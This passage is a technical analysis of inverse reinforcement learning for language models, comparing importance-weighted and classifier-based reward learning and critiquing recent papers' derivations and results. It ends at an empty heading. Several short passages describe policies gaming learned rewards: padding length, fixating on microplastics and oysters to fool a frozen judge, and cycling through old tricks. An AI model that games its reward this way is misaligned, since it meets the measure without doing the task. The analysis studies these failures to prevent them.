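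In 2016, Finn and colleagues assumed that all demonstrations came from a single Gaussian distribution over trajectories, and computed its mean and variance. This assumption did only modest harm in the point-mass test, but a single Gaussian can have the wrong shape. If half the demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the Gaussian's density is highest in the middle, on the obstacle. The approach has no direct equivalent for text, because proofs can't be averaged.

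Finn and colleagues suggest using the reward model's own density, p̃ = exp(r)/Z, which needs no extra model. Z then appears on both sides of the equation that estimates it, so training has to find the value that makes the two sides equal. The mixture density contains r, but the gradient must treat that density as a constant. Given enough data and a flexible enough reward model, the rewards still settle at log p for every response that the policy can write, so the error disappears by the end of training.

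The error can be large early in training. If all four rewards start at zero, the true Z is 4, but the estimate from the lagging policy's mixture is 5.4. A's first update is then +0.02, while the exact gradient gives +0.25. The estimate makes A's probability under the reward model too high, so the downward term in the update nearly cancels the upward one. If a response has zero probability under the policy, the two terms cancel completely and its reward doesn't change. Using the model's own density keeps the importance weights moderate but slows learning about expert responses that the policy rarely writes.

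The same paper allows for a separately trained density model, and for text the natural candidate is a language model fine-tuned on the expert text. It gives every response a normalised probability. If the policy began with supervised fine-tuning, a frozen copy from that stage will do, and it requires only one more scoring pass per rollout.

Small errors in the fine-tuned model's log-probabilities add up over long rollouts. If a very good fit still gives log-probabilities that are too low by 0.02 per token, the error over 1,000 tokens is 20, and an expert rollout that the policy almost never writes gets a weight 485 million times too large. If the error varies between expert rollouts, a single rollout can receive nearly all the downward push in its batch. A model that has memorised the expert rollouts makes the opposite error. It gives them too high a probability, so their weights are too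 small and their rewards rise too far. Scoring each expert rollout with a model fine-tuned only on the others would avoid this, but would require training more than one model.

Using a fine-tuned model to estimate the density also brings back some of the copying that the method was meant to improve on. For expert responses the policy rarely writes, the reward tends towards their log-probability under the fine-tuned model, a value that supervised fine-tuning could have provided directly.

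When the expert is itself a language model, the engineer can use its own probabilities if they are available. But the company that runs a closed model may return only the text, or only the probabilities of the few most likely tokens at each position, so the engineer still has to estimate p̃ from samples. Even complete probabilities can be wrong if the expert's rollouts were filtered or edited. If a team keeps only the teacher's correct solutions, and the teacher solves a given problem a quarter of the time, each remaining solution is four times as probable in the filtered data as under the teacher. Hand editing changes the distribution in ways that no such factor can correct.

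For long responses, the reward model's own density seems safer, because its errors shrink during training and its importance weights stay below the ceiling. A fine-tuned density is easier to justify for short answers, because errors accumulate over fewer tokens.

### How large the expert's share should be

When mixing distributions, Hesterberg generally draws 10% to 50% of the sample from the target distribution and finds that results are not very sensitive to this share unless it is close to zero. Owen suggests 10% or 50%.

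In one of Hesterberg's tests, taking a tenth of the draws from the target distribution removed most of the error. He used 40 draws to estimate the mean of the target, a bell curve centred at 0. He varied the share drawn from the target and took the rest from a curve centred at 2.33. With normalised weights, the mean squared error was 0.68 when no draws came from the target, 0.115 when a tenth did, and 0.032 when half did. Drawing all 40 from the target gave 0.025.

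He recommends a larger share when the other sampler matches the target poorly, when the same sample has to estimate many quantities, or when the weights are normalised. Reward learning usually meets all three conditions, because the policy lags behind the reward, the gradient has one component for every parameter, and the update uses normalised weights. By that reasoning, the half-and-half mixture in the formula is a sensible default.

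But Hesterberg can compute the target density, at least up to a constant, whereas here p̃ is a guess. The table below shows the tradeoff in the four-response example. The variances assume that p̃ is correct. The last two columns give the error in a response's settled reward, relative to the others, when p̃ is held fixed at a fifth of the correct value for that response and is correct for the rest.

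| Expert share of the sample | Variance of one weight | Error in A's reward | Error in B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 3.5 | −1.13 | −0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.34 | −1.53 | −0.39 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | −1.60 | −1.16 |

A sample made entirely of expert rollouts would have the lowest variance, but the reward model would then have nothing to compare them with, and its scores would repeat log p̃ for every response. A smaller share protects B, which the policy also produces, but gives A little protection. The zeros in the first row assume unlimited samples; in a finite batch, that row has the unbounded loss. If the fitted density may be poor, a share nearer 0.1 therefore seems wiser than a half. A half is reasonable with the model's own density, where the last two columns don't apply.

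The chapter *Multiple Importance Sampling* in Veach's 1997 thesis points out that the technique doesn't turn several bad samplers into a good one. If a strong response appears in neither the expert data nor the policy's output, no mix of the two will contain it.

A source with a very small share may also contribute too few draws to be useful, as He and Owen point out. They quote a bound by Veach on how much more variance the mixture weight can have than any other valid way of weighting the same draws. For an estimate of Z from 16 rollouts with known densities, the excess is at most Z²/16 if each of two sources supplies 8, but the limit rises to 15Z²/16 if one source supplies a single rollout. The actual excess may be far smaller.

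Adding expert rollouts can also make the estimate of Z noisier when the policy is already a good sampler. If the policy's probabilities match exp(r)/Z exactly, policy rollouts alone estimate Z without error, and rollouts from an expert who behaves differently only add noise. Owen notes this drawback of defensive mixtures in general. The added noise is minor in the four-response example. When all rewards are zero and the policy writes each response a quarter of the time, drawing half the sample from the expert raises the variance of w/Z from 0 to 0.12.

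For language models, the dataset often determines the expert share. Each prompt has its own Z, so its comparison sample can include only expert rollouts for that prompt, and many datasets have one worked solution per problem. With one solution and seven policy rollouts, the expert share is 1/8 and the ceiling on a weight's ratio to Z is 8. An engineer can bring the ceiling back to 2 by using ½p̃ + ½q as the density, averaging the expert and policy weights separately, and giving each average half the total. Half of the estimate then depends on the single expert rollout, so this lowers the largest weight without adding information.

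Whatever the share of expert rollouts, it's better to fix the number from each source than to choose each rollout's source at random. In the half-and-half example, taking exactly eight from each source instead of tossing a coin for each of the 16 rollouts cuts the variance of the estimated Z by a third. In a simulation of a power company's oil stocks, Hesterberg found that fixing the numbers, with normalised weights, made estimates of one quantity 1.1 times as efficient and estimates of another 1.9 times as efficient. This requires no extra rollouts, and guided cost learning already does it if its batches of demonstrations and pooled rollouts have fixed sizes.

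## Choosing between a weighted likelihood and a classifier

An engineer can get the same reward update without computing importance weights by training a classifier, called a *discriminator*, to tell expert rollouts from policy rollouts. Its output D(τ) is the estimated probability that a rollout τ came from the expert, given that half the rollouts in the sample did. In their paper on generative adversarial networks, Finn and colleagues proved that the classifier's loss and the weighted loss have the same gradient if the classifier uses the policy's own probabilities. Four recent language-model methods leave those probabilities out, which changes what the reward means.

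### A classifier with the same gradient

If the expert writes a rollout with probability p and the policy with probability q, the best possible discriminator outputs p/(p + q). An ordinary discriminator has to learn this whole fraction from examples. But the engineer can compute q, so the network only needs to learn p. Putting the maximum-entropy model exp(r)/Z in place of p gives

D(τ) = (exp(r)/Z) / (exp(r)/Z + q)

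This is the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), applied to the *logit* x = r − log Z − log q. The reward model outputs r, −log Z is one extra trainable number, and log q is the rollout's log-probability under the policy. The loss is the usual *cross-entropy* for a classifier, which is the average of −log D(τ) over expert rollouts plus the average of −log(1 − D(τ)) over policy rollouts.

The proof takes three steps:

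1. Find the Z that minimises the loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives Z as the average of exp(r) / (½ exp(r)/Z + ½q) over the pooled rollouts. This is the mixture estimate of Z that uses the reward model's own density for the expert.
2. Compare the reward gradients. Cross-entropy pushes an expert rollout's score up with strength 1 − D(τ) and a policy rollout's score down with strength D(τ). The expert's push is the same as a full push of 1 upwards and a push of D(τ) downwards. Every rollout in the pool therefore has a downward push of D(τ), and the expert rollouts also have their full upward push, just as in the weighted loss.
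3. Compare the policy updates. The policy trains to lower the average of log(1 − D(τ)) − log D(τ), which works out as log q + log Z − r. Lowering it raises the average reward plus entropy, which is also the policy's objective in guided cost learning.

The second step also shows that a rollout's importance weight, divided by Z, is exactly 2D(τ). In a half-and-half batch of n rollouts, the normalised weight is 2D(τ)/n, so a rollout that is equally likely to have come from either source gets a 1/n share of the downward push. The mixture weight never exceeds 2Z because D(τ) is a probability and so is at most 1.

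Like the mixture, the classifier at first learns slowly from expert responses that the policy rarely writes. When all rewards are zero and the policy writes response A only 1 per cent of the time, the classifier already gives A a 95 per cent probability of coming from the expert, so each expert rollout of A pushes A's score up at only 5 per cent of full strength.

The classifier has an advantage over the weighted loss in small batches because it learns Z over many batches instead of normalising within each one. It can therefore train on one expert rollout and one policy rollout per prompt. However, one trainable number can't represent the Z of every prompt, so the reward model has to learn each prompt's constant as part of its score. In the weighted loss, this constant cancels.

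The weighted loss is equivalent to this classifier only when the mixture uses the reward model's own density. The equivalence doesn't hold if an engineer estimates the expert's density with a separate fine-tuned model.

### What the score means with and without log q

With log q in the logit, the classifier is at its best when exp(r)/Z = p, so r settles at log p plus a constant. Without it, the network's score has to supply the whole logit, which is log(p/q). For the four-response example, the scores are:

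| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert probability | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Policy probability | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Score with log q in the logit | −0.69 | −1.20 | −1.90 | −3.00 |
| Score without log q | 1.61 | −0.29 | −0.69 | −1.39 |
| Score without log q, once the policy matches the expert | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Apart from a constant, the plain classifier's scores are the ones that the likelihood gave when roboticists dropped the division by q.

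For imitation alone, it hardly matters whether the classifier includes log q. The policy can train on the whole logit either way, and the logit equals log(p/q) once the classifier has converged. After a policy update, however, a classifier with log q adjusts at once because q is one of its inputs, while a plain classifier keeps rewarding A for being rare until it has trained on new rollouts.

The classifier's score becomes less useful for training another policy as the original policy improves. Suppose a team freezes the reward and trains a new policy to maximise reward plus entropy. If the reward is r = log p, the new policy matches the expert. If it is the plain score from the start of training, the new policy writes A 77 per cent of the time, while the expert does so 50 per cent of the time. If it is the plain score from the end of training, every score is zero, so the new policy writes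 each response a quarter of the time.

A frozen plain score is still a sound reward if the team has kept q, the old policy that the classifier trained against, and penalizes the new policy by an amount equal to its KL divergence from q. The best new policy is then proportional to q × p/q, which is p. A first-round classifier can meet this condition easily, since language-model training often includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

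Generative adversarial imitation learning (Ho and Ermon, 2016) uses the plain classifier. Finn and colleagues note that its users discard the discriminator and keep only the policy. They point to a 2016 text generator by Yu and colleagues, which trained on the classifier's probability and did not use q, even though the model could compute it. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) puts the policy's probability back into the classifier, one action at a time. These systems are now mainly of historical interest, but their two kinds of classifier are still the options for language models.

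### Why the language-model methods leave q out

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) and *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) derive their methods without importance weights. Both start from the policy that maximises reward minus β times its KL divergence from a fixed reference model. This policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref exp(r/β), where π_ref is the answer's probability under the reference model. Both papers look for the reward that makes the expert's answers most probable under this policy. Up to a constant factor, the gradient is the average of ∇r over expert answers minus its average over the policy's answers.

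This is correct for a policy that has finished training on the current reward. In practice, both methods sample answers from a policy that has only partly caught up with the reward, and the weights are meant to correct for that. The missing weight would be π_ref exp(r/β)/q, which should be easier to handle than exp(r)/q because the policy starts as the reference model, so at first the weights differ only because the rewards do.

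This weight may be impossible to compute for a model that reasons before it answers. Many expert datasets contain only final answers, so the critic can compare only those. The probability that the policy gives a certain answer is a sum over all the reasoning that could lead to it, which Cai and colleagues call computationally impractical to compute. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) faces the same obstacle because its judge isn't given the reasoning. Zeng and colleagues and Fanconi and colleagues score full responses, so they could have included log q, but they didn't.

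### Four losses and what they reward

Zeng and colleagues pair each expert answer with a policy answer to the same prompt and minimise −log σ(r(expert) − r(policy)), where σ is the sigmoid. This is the standard loss for learning from human preferences, with the expert answer always marked as preferred. For a fixed policy, r converges to log(p/q) plus a constant for each prompt. Subtracting log q from each score in the loss would make r converge to log p instead.

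They present this loss as an intuitive way to follow the gradient they derived, but the two can lead to different policies. With the derived gradient, the policy stops changing when it matches the expert. With the pairwise loss and a penalty coefficient of 1, as in their formula, the reward and the policy both stop changing when the policy is proportional to the square root of π_ref × p. If the reference model is the starting policy in the four-response example, the final policy writes A 25 per cent of the time, half as often as the expert. With a coefficient of 0.05, it writes A 47 per cent of the time, so the discrepancy is serious only when the penalty is strong.

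Bou and colleagues train their judge with ordinary cross-entropy and use its probability D, rather than the logit, as the policy's only reward. The reward is 0.83, 0.43, 0.33 and 0.20 for responses A to D, and becomes 0.5 for all four when the policy matches the expert. They chose the probability because it made training more stable, and cite related work showing that the unbounded logit can give high-variance policy gradients.

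Cai and colleagues' critic is a language model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. In the basic version, the verdict labels a single answer as the expert's or the policy's, and reinforcement learning rewards the critic for each correct label. Unlike a critic trained with cross-entropy, one rewarded only for accuracy does best by always giving the more likely label. In the example, it would always label A as the expert's and the other three as the policy's. B would then get no more reward than D, although the expert writes B six times as often.

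Their final version shows the critic an expert answer and a policy answer together and lets it declare a tie. When the policy matches the expert, guessing earns the critic 0.5 on average. Declaring a tie earned it 0.55 in one of their best settings, so a well-trained critic declares a tie and the policy gets a steady reward instead of a random one. On the DeepMath mathematics dataset, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 41.3 per cent with the full method, 38.6 without ties and 36.9 with the single-answer critic. The standard errors are about 1.9 points, so the gain from allowing ties could be noise.

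Fanconi and colleagues call their method R-AIRL, after adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, but their classifier leaves out the policy's probability. They train it with cross-entropy to score tokens and use its logit as the reward. They also changed the labels to count policy rollouts as positive examples, along with the expert rollouts, if they reach the expert's final answer. The negative examples are the remaining policy rollouts and copies of expert rollouts with errors inserted. The score therefore doesn't fade to zero as the policy improves, as long as the policy still makes mistakes.

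On problems with a single correct answer, checking whether two final answers agree is most of what a verifier does, and this check also accounts for much of the method's success. When rollouts were labelled only by source, a 3-billion-parameter model solved 31 per cent of the grade-school mathematics problems in GSM8K. Labelling by answer raised this to 56 per cent. The paper attributes the poorer result with source labels to differences in style between the expert and the policy.

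### How well these rewards train a policy

Three of the papers compare the learned reward with a true outcome reward on tasks where a program can check the answer. The table gives percentages of correct answers or, for Countdown-Code, the average score. The tasks and models differ, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Task | Paper | Fine-tuning on expert data | Learned reward | Outcome reward |
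|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B | Fanconi and colleagues | 70.1 | 85.8 | 89.0 |
| Countdown (reach 24 from four numbers), Qwen2.5-1.5B | Cai and colleagues | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| DeepMath, Qwen2.5-7B | Cai and colleagues | 42.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Four-digit multiplication, Qwen3 with a 4B judge | Bou and colleagues | 0.5 | 94.9 | 93.8 |
| Countdown-Code (a programming variant), Qwen3 with a 32B judge | Bou and colleagues | 44.9 | 87.8 | 85.8 |
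| Chemical formula from a text description of a molecule, Qwen3 with a 32B judge | Bou and colleagues | 94.5 | 81.6 | 67.9 |

The learned reward usually beats fine-tuning, but some of the fine-tuned models are weak baselines. Bou and colleagues' reference answers contain no intermediate steps, so fine-tuning on them teaches a model to give the product of two four-digit numbers without working it out. Fine-tuning did best in the chemistry task, where step-by-step reasoning seems less important. R-AIRL beat fine-tuning in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset, and both losses were with Llama 3.1 8B.

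The learned reward beat the true outcome reward in the chemistry task, and the judge's ability to score one wrong answer above another may help explain why. The outcome reward gives no signal when all the sampled answers to a prompt are wrong, which happened often early on. Bou and colleagues also trained longer with the learned reward than with the outcome reward. On multiplication and Countdown-Code, the confidence intervals for the two rewards overlap. The size of the judge made a clearer difference. On Countdown-Code, the score was 71.8 with a judge of 1.7 billion parameters and 87.8 with one of 32 billion.

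All three papers also report a checkpoint chosen by its performance on held-out questions. This is ordinary practice, but it uses the checks that the methods are supposed to do without. It matters more here than in most training because a run can go wrong while the learned reward is still rising, as Fanconi and colleagues saw when they scored every token. Their Qwen2.5-7B model reached 85.8 per cent on GSM8K when they scored only the end of each response, but 38.4 per cent when they scored every token.

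When no program can check the answer, the evidence comes from judges. GPT-5 judged poems from Cai and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model better than the expert's 25 per cent of the time, compared with 5.9 per cent for the fine-tuned model. Bou and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write abstracts for grant proposals from their titles alone. Scientists who saw a real and a generated abstract side by side mistook the real one for the fake 55 per cent of the time, but they had done so 44 per cent of the time before the training, and the margins of error are about 9 points. Five language-model judges were fooled much less often, in 35 per cent of cases after training and no more than 4 per cent before.

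Zeng and colleagues raised a 1-billion-parameter summarisation model's win rate against its 6.9-billion-parameter teacher from 24 to 33 per cent. The teacher had been trained on human preferences, so the expert data indirectly reflected them.

After two rounds of training on dialogues with Mistral 7B, the reward model's average accuracy on RewardBench, a public set of answer pairs with known preferences, was 69.8 per cent, up from 55.9. Accuracy on ordinary chat rose from 37 to 80 per cent, but accuracy on safety questions fell from 62 to 49 per cent, about what guessing would give. Training a reward model to distinguish expert dialogue from one model's dialogue needn't teach it anything about refusing dangerous requests.

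Other tests of reuse went better than the fixed point of a plain classifier would suggest. Fanconi and colleagues used reward models built on Llama and Qwen3, trained on each of three datasets, to pick the best of 16 answers from a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 model. Accuracy rose by 1.9 to 13.0 points across all 18 combinations, probably because the reward models were trained with answer-based labels, and an arithmetic error is wrong whichever model makes it. Cai and colleagues' critic, which has no such labels, raised their smallest model's DeepMath accuracy from 41.3 to 53.6 per cent by choosing among 16 answers in a knockout tournament. The critic had trained with that same model, so the result doesn't test transfer to another one.

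### Keeping the classifier and the policy in balance

Researchers disagree about whether to slow the policy or the classifier. Fanconi and colleagues train the classifier alone for 250 steps and then update it three times for every policy update, because they worry that it will fall behind. Bou and colleagues worry that the classifier will get too far ahead and leave the policy with no useful signal, so they skip its update whenever its recent accuracy is above a threshold. Cai and colleagues use one language model as both policy and critic, and set the balance through the weights of the two losses. Zeng and colleagues alternate between longer rounds of reward training and policy training, with a KL penalty to limit how far the policy moves.

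Fanconi and colleagues also clip extreme rewards, but this seems to make little difference. A 3-billion-parameter model solved 58 per cent of GSM8K problems without clipping and between 52 and 58 per cent with various clipping limits.

Freezing the judge would avoid the balancing problem, but the policy can then learn to exploit the judge. Bou and colleagues trained a model to write abstracts that a fixed judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, would take for real biomedical abstracts. The reward rose steadily, and by the end 125 of 128 abstracts were about microplastics and Pacific oysters. When they instead trained a judge alongside the policy, the policy learned to write about biomedical topics and its output stayed varied.

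A judge can also stop detecting tricks it caught earlier in training. Cai and colleagues found that the policy then returned to those tricks, cycling through a fixed set. They draw half of the judge's examples from a store of all earlier policy answers. Without this store, accuracy on DeepMath fell from 41.3 to 35.4 per cent, no better than fine-tuning. Fanconi and colleagues keep the 50 most recent batches for the same purpose. Bou and colleagues added old answers only in the grant experiment, where they also scored the policy with a slowly moving average of the judge's parameters. Even so, the fooling rate in that experiment rose and fell repeatedly, as did Cai and colleagues' rewards on poetry.

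None of these methods corrects for the age of the stored answers, and this shifts the reward. A plain classifier compares the expert with the mixture of policies in its training data. Suppose half of the policy answers in the four-response example come from the starting policy and half from a current policy that already matches the expert. The score for A then settles at +0.51 and the score for D at −0.92, when both should be zero. The classifier therefore keeps pushing the policy towards A after the policy has reached the right proportions. If only a tenth of the answers are old, the scores are +0.08 and −0.26. Putting the log of the pooled density in the logit would remove this error, but only where the probability of a full response is available. For critics that receive only final answers, using a smaller share of old answers reduces the error but risks more forgetting.

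## Running the method on a language model

rePIRL keeps the policy's probabilities, which the four classifier methods leave out. Wu and colleagues released it in February 2026. They compute an explicit importance weight for a policy rollout and use it to train a process reward model, so among recent language-model methods theirs is the closest to guided cost learning. They call it the first work to generalise inverse reinforcement learning to language-model reasoning, but *Your Reward Function for RL is Your Best PRM for Search* (2025) had already learned a process reward model from correct reasoning traces with an adversarial version.

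The policies were two open models from Alibaba, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Base, with 3 and 4 billion parameters. They trained on 7,000 mathematics problems and 7,000 coding problems from a public dataset built for PRIME. The expert was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, which wrote four solutions to each problem, or 28,000 per domain. Each policy trained on mathematics first, then continued from that checkpoint on coding. The reward model started as a second copy of the same base model, with an extra output layer that scores every token.

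The method also needs a program that checks final answers. It uses the results to sort the policy rollouts and to compute part of the policy's reward. rePIRL therefore doesn't learn from expert text alone, although it needs no labels for individual steps.

### One iteration

1. Sample four rollouts from the current policy for each prompt in the batch.
2. Fetch Claude's four solutions to the same prompts.
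3. Check the final answers. A rollout gets an outcome reward of 1 if its answer is correct and 0 if not.
4. Give each failed policy rollout the weight exp(r)/π, where π is the policy's probability of writing it. Divide by the sum of the weights.
5. Move the correct policy rollouts to the expert side, as extra expert rollouts.
6. Update the reward model. The update raises the average token score of the expert rollouts and lowers that of the failed rollouts, each in proportion to its normalised weight.
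7. Score the policy rollouts with the updated reward model. Multiply the process reward by 0.05 for the 3B model or 0.1 for the 4B model, and add the outcome reward.
8. Update the policy on these combined rewards.

The weights in step 4 are too large to compute directly. If a response has 1,000 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.3, then 1/π is e³⁰⁰, or about 10¹³⁰, while standard 32-bit floating-point numbers only go up to about 10³⁸. Wu and colleagues therefore work with log w = r − log π and apply a softmax, which exponentiates the log-weights and divides by their sum. Softmax code subtracts the largest log-weight before exponentiating, which prevents overflow, but a single rollout can still receive nearly all of the downward push.

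For step 8 they use RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), which compares each rollout's reward with the average reward of the other three rollouts for the same prompt. Suppose two of the four rollouts are correct, and the process rewards are 0.8 and 0.2 for the correct ones and 0.4 and −0.4 for the incorrect ones. With a factor of 0.05 on the process reward, the combined rewards are 1.04, 1.01, 0.02 and −0.02, and RLOO turns them into +0.70, +0.66, −0.66 and −0.71. The process reward then has little effect beyond ranking rollouts with the same outcome. But the method doesn't fix the scale of the process reward, so the factor alone doesn't show how much influence the process reward had. If the process rewards were twenty times as large, they would count about as much as the outcome.

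They also drop prompts on which the policy's accuracy is below 20 or above 80 per cent. If they measure accuracy on the four rollouts, every remaining prompt has between one and three correct answers, so it supplies at least one failed rollout for the comparison sample and one correct rollout for the expert side.

### What relabelling does to the reward

Wu and colleagues moved the correct rollouts to the expert side because adversarial training was unstable in their early experiments. In the four-response example, suppose A and B reach the correct answer, and C and D don't. Half the policy's rollouts are then correct, so on average two of its four rollouts are added to Claude's four. The table is for the case where the expert's wrong answers stay in the expert data and all rewards are still zero.

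| | A (correct) | B (correct) | C (wrong) | D (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of expert side, no relabelling | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Share of expert side, with relabelling | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Downward push, no relabelling | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Downward push, with relabelling | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Update, no relabelling | +0.25 | +0.05 | −0.10 | −0.20 |
| Update, with relabelling | +0.40 | +0.47 | −0.40 | −0.47 |

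Relabelling separates correct from incorrect solutions much more sharply. It also gives the reward model correct solutions in the policy's own style, so the model can't succeed just by detecting Claude's prose. Answer-based labels helped R-AIRL for much the same reason.

The tradeoff is that the reward model learns less from the expert data than it could. When the expert prefers A to B but the policy writes B more often, training now raises the reward for B more than for A. If A is a concise proof and B is a rambling but ultimately successful one, the reward model learns the wrong preference between them. This matters particularly for a process reward because Wu and colleagues want it to capture the quality and conciseness of the steps, which a check on the final answer ignores. A rollout that reaches the correct answer through a mistake also counts as expert work, so training raises the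 reward for all its tokens, including the mistaken ones.

The rewards also no longer converge. Correct responses never enter the comparison sample, so nothing pushes their rewards down, and those rewards can rise for as long as training continues, even with unlimited samples. The importance weights still divide the downward push among the failed rollouts, but their sum no longer estimates Z because it leaves out every correct response. The resulting reward model is closer to a classifier of right and wrong answers than to a model of how Claude writes.

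### Where the algorithm departs from the derivation

Besides relabelling, the paper's printed algorithm differs from its mathematics in how it handles the comparison sample. To prove that their loss is equivalent to a discriminator's, Wu and colleagues draw this sample from the expert and the policy together and divide by the mixture density, ½ exp(r)/Z + ½π. The algorithm divides by π alone, and its weighted sum runs over policy rollouts only. Wu and colleagues do include an instruction to combine the policy and expert rollouts, but they don't explain its purpose.

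The difference affects stability, because the printed algorithm lacks both the lower bound on the loss and the upper bound on the weights. A short run may not need them. The reward model's learning rate is 3 × 10⁻⁸, about a seventeenth of the policy's. If the batch size of 128 counts prompts, two passes over 7,000 problems in mini-batches of 32 give at most about 440 reward updates. Training could well end before the scores change much, but someone who used the algorithm for a longer run or with a higher learning rate couldn't rely on that.

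The printed loss also divides the sum over expert rollouts by the number of prompts times four, which is correct if Claude's solutions are the only expert rollouts. If two correct policy rollouts are added and the divisor stays the same, the upward strengths add up to 1.5 while the downward strengths still add up to 1. Adding a constant to every score would then lower the loss, so the scores could drift upwards together. RLOO would cancel a drift that was the same for all rollouts to a prompt, so the policy might not be affected, but the scores would be harder to compare between checkpoints.

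The loss also differs from the derivation in that it averages the token scores of a rollout instead of adding them up, as the maximum-entropy model requires. Wu and colleagues say they do this to prevent reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without doing the task better. Suppose the expert's solutions have 1,600 tokens and the policy's have 400. A reward model trained on sums can separate them by adding 0.01 to every token's score, which gives the expert 16 points and the policy 4. The policy would then learn to write more. With averages, the same change raises both scores by 0.01, so it doesn't separate them.

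The weight appears to still use the sum of the token scores, which is the better choice. If it also used the average, the rewards would converge where the average token score equals the log-probability of the whole response, plus a constant. For example, if two expert solutions of 500 and 1,000 tokens had log-probabilities of −150 and −300, their average scores would have to differ by 150. With sums, a score of −0.3 per token fits both.

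Averaging over tokens in the loss but not in the importance weight is a milder change. It shrinks the upward and downward updates to a response's score by the same factor, so they would still balance at the same point if each response had its own adjustable score. When responses share a network's parameters, the update is no longer the gradient of the likelihood. A token in a 1,600-token response changes the network a quarter as much as one in a 400-token response.

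The softmax runs over a whole mini-batch of responses to different prompts, although each prompt has its own Z. With unlimited data, this would do no harm in the original loss, because the rewards would settle at log p plus one constant shared by all prompts instead of a separate constant for each. In a batch of ordinary size, however, a prompt whose failed rollouts have the largest weights gets most of the downward push on rewards, and failures on the other prompts get almost none.

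The version Wu and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026 still uses the mixture density in the proof but only the policy's probability in the algorithm. The paper links to a code repository, and only the code could show which one they ran. Until someone checks it, the results below are evidence for rePIRL as an overall method, but not for a particular form of the weight.

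### Results against outcome-reward training

The natural baseline is the same policy training with RLOO, using only the outcome reward and no expert data. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved across five mathematics tests and two coding tests.

| | Starting model | Fine-tuned on Claude's solutions | Fine-tuned, then RLOO | RLOO | rePIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, 3B | 28.4 | 20.6 | 25.7 | 31.7 | 33.5 |
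| Maths, 4B | 30.5 | 25.7 | 34.7 | 38.4 | 41.6 |
| Coding, 3B | 22.5 | 21.4 | 21.6 | 24.1 | 27.7 |
| Coding, 4B | 34.0 | 31.5 | 35.3 | 35.5 | 39.8 |

rePIRL beats fine-tuning followed by RLOO by 4.5 to 7.8 points, although both methods have access to the same information, Claude's solutions and the answer checks. But fine-tuning on Claude's solutions made both models worse than when they started, and RLOO alone did better than RLOO after fine-tuning in every row. The gap shows that a reward model can learn something useful from expert text even when copying that text makes a model worse. It is weaker evidence of how rePIRL would compare with fine-tuning that had worked.

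The 3B model scores 1.8 points higher in mathematics with rePIRL than with RLOO alone, and most of that gain comes from one test. AIME 2024, a competition for strong American school students, has 30 problems. The model solved three of them with rePIRL (10.0 per cent) and one with RLOO (3.3 per cent). The two extra problems contribute 1.3 of the 1.8 points because each of the five tests counts equally. The starting model had also solved three, so rePIRL only avoided a loss there. The other four tests contribute the remaining 0.5 points, and RLOO was ahead on two of them, MATH-500 and OlympiadBench.

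The paper's text puts the same gain at 2.8 points. A separate table comparing algorithms for training the policy has lower RLOO scores on four of the five tests. The RLOO scores in that table average 30.7, although the table prints 31.7. The 2.8 is probably the difference between 30.7 and rePIRL's 33.5. The paper doesn't explain why the same baseline has two sets of scores.

The 4B model's gain of 3.2 points is spread more evenly. Without AIME it is still 2.5 points, with improvements on MinervaMath, AMC and OlympiadBench. One attempt at AIME's 30 problems can give 13.3 or 16.7 per cent but not the reported 16.0, so that score must come from a different procedure or a mistake. PRIME was a stronger baseline than RLOO for this model, at 39.3, and rePIRL leads it by only 2.3 points.

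The main table reports one score per test, without error bars. A rough calculation from the test sizes gives each mathematics average a standard error of about 1.7 points, before counting variation between training runs. The error in the difference between the two methods may be smaller, because they answer the same problems, but a gain of 1.8 points could clearly be due to chance. Wu and colleagues have since added a better measurement, with 16 sampled answers per problem instead of one, and it reduces the mathematics gains over RLOO to 0.7 and 1.2 points. These gains are small for a method that needs 28,000 solutions from a stronger model and a second network as large as the policy.

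The coding results look better. The 3B model gained 3.6 points and the 4B model gained 4.3, putting them 2.0 and 3.4 points ahead of the best of the other baselines. Both gains come mainly from a set of LeetCode problems, on which rePIRL gained 6.1 points with each model. The scores fit a set of 180 problems, so each model solved 11 more, which is only a little more than one standard error if the two sets of answers are independent. On LiveCodeBench the gains were 0.9 and 2.6 points.

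Some reassurance comes from repeating the comparison with other ways of training the policy. PPO trains an extra network to predict how well a rollout will do, and GRPO rescales the rewards within each group of rollouts. Adding the process reward to each of them gave the 3B model these gains, in points:

| Policy training | Maths | Maths without AIME | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2.4 | 0.6 | 3.8 |
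| GRPO | 1.9 | 0.7 | 3.1 |
| RLOO | 1.8 | 0.5 | 3.6 |

All three baselines solved exactly one AIME problem, so the same few problems inflate the mathematics column each time. The coding gain is steadier and comes from three separate pairs of runs, although all three pairs use the same test problems. The process reward probably helps these models write code. For mathematics, the evidence is consistent with a small benefit or none.

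Training with the method takes about as long as training with PRIME, its nearest competitor. On eight GPUs, training the 3B model on mathematics took 13.3 hours with the method and 14.6 hours with PRIME. Both methods train a reward model alongside the policy, unlike plain RLOO.

### What the ablations test

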